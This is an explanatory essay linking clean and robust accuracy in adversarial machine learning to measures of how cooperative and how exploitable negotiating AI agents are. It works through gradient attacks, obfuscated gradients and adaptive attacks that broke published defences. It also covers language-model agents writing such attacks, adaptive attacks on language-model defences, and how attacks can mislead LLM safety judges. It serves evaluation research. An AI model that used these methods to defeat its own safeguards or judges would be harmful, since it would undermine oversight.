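# Reporting how cooperative and how exploitable an AI agent is: lessons from clean and robust accuracy in adversarial machine learning

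## Two pairs of numbers: accuracy under attack and cooperation under exploitation

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine-learning systems whose inputs may come from someone who wants the system to fail. Much of the field works on image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "panda" or "truck". Researchers report two scores for each classifier, how often it is right on ordinary pictures and how often it is right when an attacker may alter them. In a newer line of research, people study a similar pair of questions about AI agents that deal with other agents, for example in a negotiation. Such an agent should reach outcomes that are good for both sides without giving its resources away to any partner that has learned how to take them. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, argued that language models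 might eventually take part in a large fraction of all interactions, and that developers should test how well the models solve cooperation problems before deploying them.

### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier GoogLeNet then changed its label from "panda", at 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99.3%.

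The direction of the shift comes from the network itself. Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each value in the picture, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by the same small step ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

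Here x is the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method and explained that it works because many small changes add up. In a model that multiplies its inputs by weights and sums them, the step moves the sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With a step of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an average weight size of 0.1, the sum moves by about 9, although each term moves by only 0.003 on average.

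A test of resistance to such attacks has to limit what the attacker may change, since otherwise the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The permitted changes make up the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the usual perturbation set lets each colour value move by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, a budget written as 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, explains that researchers choose such thresholds so that the true label should stay the same. A budget that is too large makes the test meaningless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform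 grey square.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within the pixel budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the budget is a highly limited model of real threats, but defends it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

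Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every modification in the perturbation set, so an input counts as wrong if any one modification causes an error. The set includes leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes reporting both as the standard practice for a new robust model. In its survey of 98 CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

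The second figure is an estimate, because a picture counts as robust only if the classifier gets every permitted version of it right, and there are too many versions to try. Counting whole steps only, each of the 3,072 values in a picture can take up to 17 positions, from 8 below its original value to 8 above, which gives about 10^3,780 versions of one photograph. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search for one version that the classifier gets wrong. Finding one proves that the picture is not robust, but failing to find one may mean either that the picture is robust or that the search was poor. The score after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it counts all the robust pictures plus any others that the attack failed to break.

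One network from Mądry and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. They trained it on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, and it labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Then they attacked it in several ways, always within the same budget of 8:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Pictures crafted against a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 56.1% |
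| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient step and moves the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. All five rows use the same network. A team that stopped after the weakest attack could have reported a robust accuracy of 86%, when the true value is at most 45.8%. Such mistakes are common in the field's early work.

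Some methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, a share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues left these methods out of their benchmark because the bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy.

### A dilemma with payoffs

Agents that interact with other agents are judged by their payoffs, not against correct labels. The interesting cases are social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly. The simplest is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

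A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any four payoffs in the same order give a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each can reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose the match continues with probability 0.9 after each round. The average match then lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds, and neither player ever knows that a given round is the last, so a player who defects always risks punishment in a later round. Chan and colleagues stress that what counts as good behaviour depends on such details, since defecting is rational in a single round but need not be in an endlessly repeated game.

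Three strategies serve as reference points. Always-cooperate and always-defect make the same move in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

We can find how much a partner could take from one of these strategies by holding the strategy fixed and looking for its best response, the strategy that earns the most against it. An agent whose policy or learning rule stays fixed while someone trains a partner against it is called a frozen agent. These strategies are simple enough that we can work out the best response by arithmetic instead of training. Defecting in every round is the best response to both always-cooperate and always-defect. It earns 5 points a round against always-cooperate, or 50 in an average match, and 10 in an average match against always-defect.

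The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round, which earns 30 points on average. A partner who cheats once, in the first round, and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 points, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 3 a round until the match ends. The match reaches its third round with probability 0.81 and lasts ten more rounds on average from there, so this partner averages 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 points. Cheating in every other round earns about 26.3, and cheating in every round earns 14.

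| Frozen agent | Earns with a copy of itself | Best response to it | Partner then earns | Agent then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | defect every round | 50 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 10 | defect every round | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | cooperate every round | 30 | 30 |

Because tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, it loses the first round against always-defect and finishes with 9 points on average, one fewer than a player who defects from the start.

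### The classifier that says "frog" and the agent that never cooperates

A classifier that returns "frog" for every picture is a counterpart to always-defect. No attack can change its answer, since the answer does not depend on the picture. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures are frogs, so its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. Its score is perfect if we measure how much accuracy an attack removes, because the attack removes none.

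*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a classifier that ignores its input ranks first if only error under attack is counted. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between narrow strips, each as wide as the distance by which the attacker may shift a point. A classifier that knows the strips makes no errors on clean points but errs on every point under attack, because a shift can always reach the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" errs on half the points in both conditions. The example is somewhat unfair, since the shift moves a point to where the other label really is correct, and a sensible perturbation set would exclude such shifts. But the problem also arises in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack,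 the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

Clean accuracy alone is also a poor guide. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits reached 99.2% accuracy on clean test images. The one-step gradient attack, which was allowed to change the images much more than is usual for photographs, cut the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

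The agents in the table above show the same pattern. Always-cooperate ties for first place in cooperation with a copy of itself, but a partner that plays the best response to it leaves it with zero points. Always-defect fully resists exploitation, because no partner can push it below the 10 points of mutual defection or earn more than 10 from it, but it never achieves mutual benefit with any partner.

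Reporting only the result under attack or exploitation is riskier for agents than for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues write a classifier's error under attack as its error on clean inputs plus the error that the attack adds. A classifier that is useless on clean pictures therefore can't have high robust accuracy, and a reader who saw only "10%" would know that something was wrong. A measure of how much a partner can take from an agent doesn't include how well the agent cooperates, so an agent that always defects gets the best possible score.

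Measuring only cooperation is the easier mistake to make. Chan and colleagues gave language models written scenarios with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma and several other games, and found that larger, instruction-tuned GPT-3 models tended to choose options that could be seen as cooperative. No partner in those scenarios adapted to the model's answers, so the result is a sort of clean accuracy. It doesn't show how much a partner trying to profit could have gained from the same models.

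### Nice, provokable and forgiving

Researchers wanted agents that both cooperate and resist exploitation before language-model agents existed. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit strategies for two tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) turned Axelrod's explanation of that success into a specification for artificial agents. An agent should be nice, meaning that it begins by cooperating, which rules out always defecting; provokable, meaning that it tries to avoid exploitation, which rules out always cooperating; and forgiving, meaning that it tries to return to mutual cooperation after a conflict.

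Their difficulty was that most games have no single action that counts as defecting. In Coins, one of their two test games, two agents move around a five-by-five board on which coins in two colours appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. An agent is selfish through its pattern of movement, so tit-for-tat has no single move to copy.

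Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained two policies, one that maximises the sum of both players' points and one that maximises the agent's own. Their agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from cooperative play, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without the departure, and adds the partner's gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperating.

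They scored each strategy on three measures. The first was its average points when paired with a copy of itself. The second, which they called safety, was its points against a selfish agent minus what a selfish agent earns against another selfish agent. The third was what a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy minus what it earns by always playing selfishly. In Coins that difference was 33 points for their tit-for-tat agent and negative for the pure cooperator and the pure defector, so only the tit-for-tat agent made cooperation pay. The first two measures came out as follows:

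| Strategy in Coins | With a copy of itself | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 |
| Their tit-for-tat agent | 63 | −16 |

The tit-for-tat agent scores 5 points lower on cooperation than the unconditional cooperator but avoids most of that agent's losses. The two columns follow the format of clean and robust accuracy, and they have the same weakness as a table with one weak attack. The −16 comes from a single opponent, a selfish policy trained independently of the agent under test. A partner trained against that agent might take more from it.

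As a partial check, Lerer and Peysakhovich froze each agent and trained a new selfish learner against it in Coins. They proposed this as a further measure of exploitability, since it tests whether a learner trained only to earn points can find a way to cheat. Learners found a way to cheat the pure cooperator, but they learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent, which earned both sides more. This is better evidence about the tit-for-tat agent than a match against a stock defector, but the learners' failure to exploit it could mean either that the agent is safe or that they searched poorly. The same ambiguity arises when an attack fails to change a classifier's label for an image.

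Both settings, then, have a fixed system, an opponent that optimises against it, and a pair of scores. But a partner in a game has no pixel budget, may make any legal move, and usually wants to profit, whereas a classifier's attacker only wants to cause an error. Adversarial machine learning has developed a set of habits for reporting its two accuracies. Which of them can a report on a cooperative agent adopt unchanged, and which must be changed or dropped?

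## Why weak attacks made defences look strong

Researchers adopted these habits after a long run of mistakes. A defence is any change to a classifier, or to the pictures it receives, that its designers expect to raise robust accuracy. Leading conferences kept accepting defences with high reported accuracy under attack, and other researchers kept finding attacks that removed most of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The designers had usually run an attack, seen it fail, and taken the failure as evidence of robustness.

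### How a defence can hide its gradients

The attacks described so far follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows only how the loss changes very close to the current picture. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to move in, even if a picture slightly further away, and well within the budget, would fool the classifier.

A defence from 2018 called thermometer encoding had this effect. It replaces each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of zeros and ones. In a version with ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the value to 0.67 doesn't change the row, so the classifier's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. But the usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is enough to lift a value of 0.68 past the threshold at 0.7. If the colour values in a picture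 cover the scale evenly, more than half of them lie within 0.031 of a threshold. The attacker can therefore still change much of what the classifier receives, but can't use the gradient to work out which changes to make.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the name obfuscated gradients to gradients that a defence's design makes useless. They examined nine defences from a single conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations of 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks, which kept to the limits that each defence's own paper had set, broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Three of the seven give an idea of the gap:

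| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The attack on thermometer encoding used the real defence to compute the classifier's output, but replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing the gradient. Because a ramp has a slope, the gradient again showed how to change the input to cause errors. Accuracy fell to 1% at half the usual perturbation limit and to zero at the full limit.

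The second row adds adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy at this budget, so adding the encoding made the network worse. The network had trained against its designers' weak attack and learned to resist only that one. In the designers' own tests, pictures crafted against a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, with full knowledge of the defence, left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge can always use those same pictures, so the designers could have seen from these results that the direct attack was working badly.

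Random resizing and padding is a defence that randomly changes each picture's size and position before the classifier receives it. The gradient differs between random draws, so a step that helps the attacker on one draw may not help on another. The designers tested an attack that used a small, fixed set of draws and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws at each step, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted a picture as successfully attacked only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times they tested it.

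PixelDefend uses a second network to nudge each picture towards a more probable one before classification. This takes a very long chain of computations, and the gradient through a chain is a product of many slopes. Fifty slopes of 0.5, for example, multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to guide an attack. The designers had therefore ruled out attacking the whole system. Athalye and colleagues ran the whole chain forwards but used a simple approximation of it to compute the gradient. If a step barely changes the picture, the simplest approximation is to treat it as not changing the picture at all.

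The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at the usual budget. The other team had tested its defence with a strong attack and reported only 16% at about half that budget, and the new attacks lowered that only to 15%. Self-reported scores favoured the teams that had attacked their own work least effectively, so a reader comparing the published figures would have put this second defence near the bottom and thermometer encoding, at 80%, near the top.

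### Thirteen defences that had passed better tests

Athalye and colleagues recommended that every paper proposing a defence include an adaptive attack, which the tester designs specifically against that defence once it is fixed. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

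To find out whether better tests had led to better defences, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences. The designers of most of these had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. One defence combined the answers of several networks, which was meant to correct individual errors, and its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the findings.

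One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, hides its gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the loss stays level for a short distance and then jumps. The gradient at each point is correct there but gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly disturbed copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps and showed the overall slope. The designers had reported 50% accuracy for the version with adversarial training, and this attack reduced it to 0.16%.

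Other designers had borrowed an adaptive attack from earlier work without fitting it to their own defence. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the picture. Its designers approximated the gradient of the reconstruction, as Athalye and colleagues had done with other defences, but didn't average over the random deletions at each step of the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging, the version with adversarial training fell from 50% accuracy under attack to 32%, whereas the same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

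The techniques needed for this were already in the literature. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way people used them, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. An attack that broke last year's defence is therefore useful as a quick check on this year's, but passing that check is little evidence of robustness. They also had some direct evidence that automated attacks are not enough. AutoAttack, a standard package of such attacks, had only partly broken two defences that their hand-built attacks broke completely, and it couldn't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious pictures.

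The argument is convincing for any fixed attack. It is weaker when a program reads each new defence and writes a new attack for it. Someone could in principle build a defence that defeats such a program, but they could also build one that defeats a particular human expert. The practical question is how often the program succeeds against published defences.

### Language-model agents as attackers

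*AutoAdvExBench* measures this. It gives a language-model agent the code of a defence, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget, and the agent must alter the pictures so that the defended classifier gets them wrong. An attack counts as successful if it brings the classifier's accuracy below half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse, and 51 from real research code. The team found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code to run for only 46.

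The team first published scores in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added stronger results in the version for a conference that July. The named models in the table are all from the AI company Anthropic:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
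| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to break 51 real defences in four stages. It got the classifier running in a usable form for 31 of them, made it possible to compute a gradient for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and extended this to many steps on 11. When the gradient was obfuscated, the model could follow it but never worked out how to repair it, which was the same problem that had misled the designers of 2018.

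These percentages understate the agents' skill for two reasons. First, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. This failure reflects difficulty with old software more than with devising attacks. Second, 100% may not be achievable, because some defences partly work. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept more than half of its clean accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so that attack did not break it by the benchmark's rule.

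The scores are also from 2025 or earlier, so agents at the end of 2026 could do at least this well. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write attack algorithms against language models and improve on the best earlier algorithms. The claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks therefore looks too strong as a prediction, though it remains good advice against simply reusing old attacks. An agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is strong, since the strongest combination in 2025 failed to break 63% of real defences, while human experts had broken most of those they studied closely.

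### When success is harder to define

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks are harder to evaluate on language models than on image classifiers. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so anyone can count an attack's successes. An attacker may want a language model to produce something harmful, and people can disagree about whether a given answer is harmful. Researchers also usually let the attacker enter any text, so there is no counterpart to the 8/255 budget. Many leading models run on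 their developers' servers and change without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this distorts the score. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that works on the model may mislead the judge too, which then counts the attack as a failure. A defence may also contain a filter that resembles the judge. In the extreme case, the defence could run the same judge, block every answer the judge flags, and so get a perfect safety score even if the judge was inaccurate.

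Some people doubt that the newer problems are harder. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be conceptually simpler than labelling every possible picture correctly. Others think the added difficulty is worth accepting in order to study real security problems instead of toy ones. Rando and colleagues recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding use small, formally defined problems where progress is measurable.

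In games with payoffs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Coins, the points show how much a partner took, so no judge is necessary. A judge is needed when an agent negotiates in ordinary language over things without an agreed value, because somebody has to decide whether a bluff or a half-kept promise counts as exploitation. A language model in that role could make the same errors as a judge of harmful text.

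### The errors that recur

The simplest error is to test a defence with a fixed attack, one not adapted to it. One of the thirteen defences compresses each picture before classifying it. Its designers took altered pictures that fooled an undefended network, compressed them, and showed that the network then labelled them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack and fooled the defended network by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

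Testing an agent against fixed opponents can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-two-tats in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs and average match length as before. It cooperates unless its partner defected in both of the last two rounds. A partner that always cooperates earns an average of 30 points per match. A partner that always defects gets 5 points in each of the first two rounds and 1 in every later round, for an average of 17.6. Anyone who tested only these two partners would conclude that exploiting the agent earns less than cooperating with it. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and earns an average of 40.5 points while the agent gets 14.2.

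It is also a mistake to judge a defence only by the attacks its designers chose. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All relied on images crafted against a separately trained copy of their network, which they considered the strongest attack available without gradients. Such attacks are often weak, as the 86% in the results of Mądry and colleagues showed. Testing many attacks may also add little if the attacks are similar. The paper on another defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, tested many attacks, but three were so similar that if one failed, the others would probably fail too. Some designers excluded strong attacks because they required too much computation. Athalye and colleagues reject that reasoning because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

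The hardest error to notice is an attack that fails for reasons of its own. The designers of the group of networks reported 48.4% accuracy at a small budget. Their attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget in size, so an attack that started from the original picture could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues left the defence alone and improved the attack one change at a time:

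| Change to the attack, each added to the ones above | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

Sometimes a defence looks strong because of a small mistake in the attack's code. In the test of another defence, the attack left out the sign operation, which makes each step full size however small the gradient is. A confident classifier's gradients are often 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so without this operation the attack barely changed the image. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard loss and 32% with an alternative whose gradients vary less in size. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code because this gap was unusually wide. Their own attack reduced the accuracy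 to zero and never triggered the defence's detector.

An attack can also run correctly but optimise the wrong objective. One defence gives each class its own detector and accepts a label only if the detector for that class approves. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' attack used part of its budget to raise the scores of detectors for wrong classes in general, although it only had to satisfy the detector for the label that the classifier gave. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

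The same thing can happen to someone who trains a partner against an agent. If the partner is rewarded for keeping the tit-for-two-tats agent's score as low as possible, its best policy is to defect in every round, which leaves the agent with 8.1 points and the partner with 17.6. Even a perfect search for the policy that minimises the agent's score would miss the partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting and scores 40.5 points.

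## Defining the two numbers for an agent

A tester has to decide what to measure before searching for partners that can exploit an agent, such as one that exploits tit-for-two-tats by alternating between defection and cooperation. A classifier's clean and robust accuracy share one definition of "correct", but an agent's cooperativeness and exploitability need separate definitions. Several choices in those definitions can change which agent scores better.

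### Actions or payoffs

The simplest measure of cooperativeness is how often an agent picks the cooperative action. Chan and colleagues used this measure in their written scenarios. In their dictator game, for example, one party divides a resource, the other must accept the split, and the model chooses between a generous, an equal and a stingy offer.

Such a count is meaningful only if the scenario has the structure its writer intended. A story about two companies is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if its outcomes have the right order of payoffs for both companies. Chan and colleagues asked crowdworkers and a language model to judge whether scenarios had the intended structure. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the judges accepted as many as 85% of the scenarios they should have rejected. A model that "defects" in a wrongly accepted scenario may not have harmed anyone.

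In games like Coins, where no single move counts as defecting, relying on action labels can prevent cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an agent that relied on them. It cooperated until its partner made a move its own cooperative policy would not have made, and then played selfishly for the rest of the match. Two such agents averaged 2 points each, no better than two selfish agents, because each treated harmless differences in movement as defection. The researchers' tit-for-tat agent, which judges moves by their effect on the points, averaged 63.

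The alternative is to measure cooperativeness by joint payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich add up both players' points, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines collective welfare as the total of all agents' returns. This total doesn't depend on how the players divide it. When an agent playing tit-for-two-tats meets a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating, the agent averages 14.2 points a match and the partner 40.5. Their total of 54.7 is 91% of the 60 points that two cooperators would earn together, so the agent looks highly cooperative even though its partner takes about three-quarters of the points.

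Multiplying the payoffs instead of adding them penalises unequal outcomes. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) uses this product, called Nash welfare, and takes its root to put the result on the same scale as a single player's payoff. For the alternating partner and its victim, the root is 24, or 80% of the 30 that two cooperators would get. The general formula first subtracts what each player would receive if they failed to agree. If that fallback is the 10 points of mutual defection, the score drops to 57%. *Welfare Diplomacy* sets the fallback to zero, which is more lenient.

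An agent can get a low payoff because it is hostile or because it plays badly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. Mukobi and colleagues faced this problem when they had language models play a version of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres, and each year a player earns one point for every centre it holds beyond the number of its military units, so everyone does well if everyone disarms. Many of the models did no better than players that moved at random, so the team also reported a proficiency score, which included how often a model's orders were legal. If a model can't produce legal orders, its low welfare score is evidence about its skill but provides little evidence about its willingness to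 cooperate.

### Which partners

A payoff also depends on the partner. The easiest option is self-play, in which copies of one agent fill every seat, as in the welfare scores of Mukobi and colleagues. But copies share habits that other agents lack. An agent could score almost perfectly in self-play by opening every match with an unusual sequence of moves, cooperating with any partner that made the same moves, and defecting against all others. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, a learning agent trained on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent cooperated with its copy in 93.4% of rounds. By the end of its matches with a simpler learner, it cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%.

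Playing with strangers is closer to what a deployed agent would face, and Mukobi and colleagues call for it as a supplement to self-play. The tester must specify which kinds of strangers the agent will meet and how often it will meet each kind. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that finding the right distribution of opponents may be infeasible, and that there may not be one.

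A fixed panel of named partners avoids this difficulty, because anyone can rerun it and compare the results. The score then depends on who is on the panel. The table gives the total payoff per round, for both players together, with the same payoffs as before and a continuation probability of 0.9:

| Agent | With always-cooperate | With tit-for-tat | With always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 6 | 6 | 5 |
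| Tit-for-tat | 6 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Always-defect | 5 | 2.3 | 2 |

Always-cooperate has the highest average over this panel, but it leads tit-for-tat only because of the last column, where the defector gets 5 points a round and always-cooperate gets 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to distinguish cooperativeness from this kind of pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent so easy to exploit. A panel for measuring joint payoff should therefore consist of partners that cooperate, at least with an agent that cooperates back, and defectors should be used in the test of exploitability.

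### Why "clean" has no ready counterpart

Measuring clean accuracy requires none of these decisions. The test pictures are fixed before anyone builds the classifier, each has one correct label, and the classifier's answers don't change either. But a partner's next move depends on what the agent has just done, so two agents that meet the same partner soon face different situations.

The right action also depends on the partner, even when the agent can't yet know who the partner is. In the first round of an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point if its partner always defects. But suppose the partner is a grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Defecting in the first round then loses the agent 16 points, because it averages at most 14 for the match instead of 30, so an answer key couldn't list one opening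 move that is correct for both partners.

If we define correct behaviour as the best response to each partner on the panel, an agent can behave correctly towards all of them and still be easy to exploit. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent that came close to this standard. It trained against a pool of simple fixed strategies and learned to adapt within a match until it was playing the best response to whichever one it faced. The researchers then froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation and forced the first agent into unfair cooperation.

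The highest possible score also depends on the partner. An agent and tit-for-tat can each earn 3 points a round by cooperating, but no agent can reach mutual cooperation with always-defect. A classifier, by contrast, could in principle score 100% on any correctly labelled test set. To adapt the convention of reporting a clean score to agents, a report therefore has to name the partners next to the number, and preferably give the score with each partner separately.

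### Exploiter's gain and agent's loss

For the second number, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. Defining the number by payoffs is safer than defining it by behaviour, because tit-for-two-tats fits that description, retaliating after two defections in a row, but is still exploited by a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

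Let p(x, a) be the partner's average payoff per round when partner x plays the frozen agent a, and let q(x, a) be the agent's own. At a continuation probability of 0.9, these are the average match totals divided by 10. Then:

exploiter's gain = p(x\*, a) − p(r, a)

agent's loss = g − q(x\*, a)

Here x\* is the highest-earning exploiter the tester found. The reference strategy r is a fixed strategy whose earnings serve as the zero point, and g is the payoff the agent could have guaranteed itself whatever its partner did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, g is 1 because a player who always defects gets at least 1 each round. Gain measures how much a partner profits by exploiting the agent, and loss is how much worse off the agent is than if it had played safe.

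With tit-for-tat as the reference strategy, the three basic strategies come out as follows. All figures are averages per round:

| Frozen agent | Best response earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Exploiter's gain | Agent earns | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

A partner that defects against always-cooperate earns 2 points a round more than a tit-for-tat partner would, and always-cooperate ends up 1 point below what it could have guaranteed. No partner can do better against tit-for-tat than by cooperating, so the partner's gain is 0. Tit-for-tat's loss is negative because it earns 2 points more than the safe payoff.

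Always-defect has a gain of 0.1 even though no partner takes anything from it. The 0.1 comes entirely from the reference strategy's wasted opening move.

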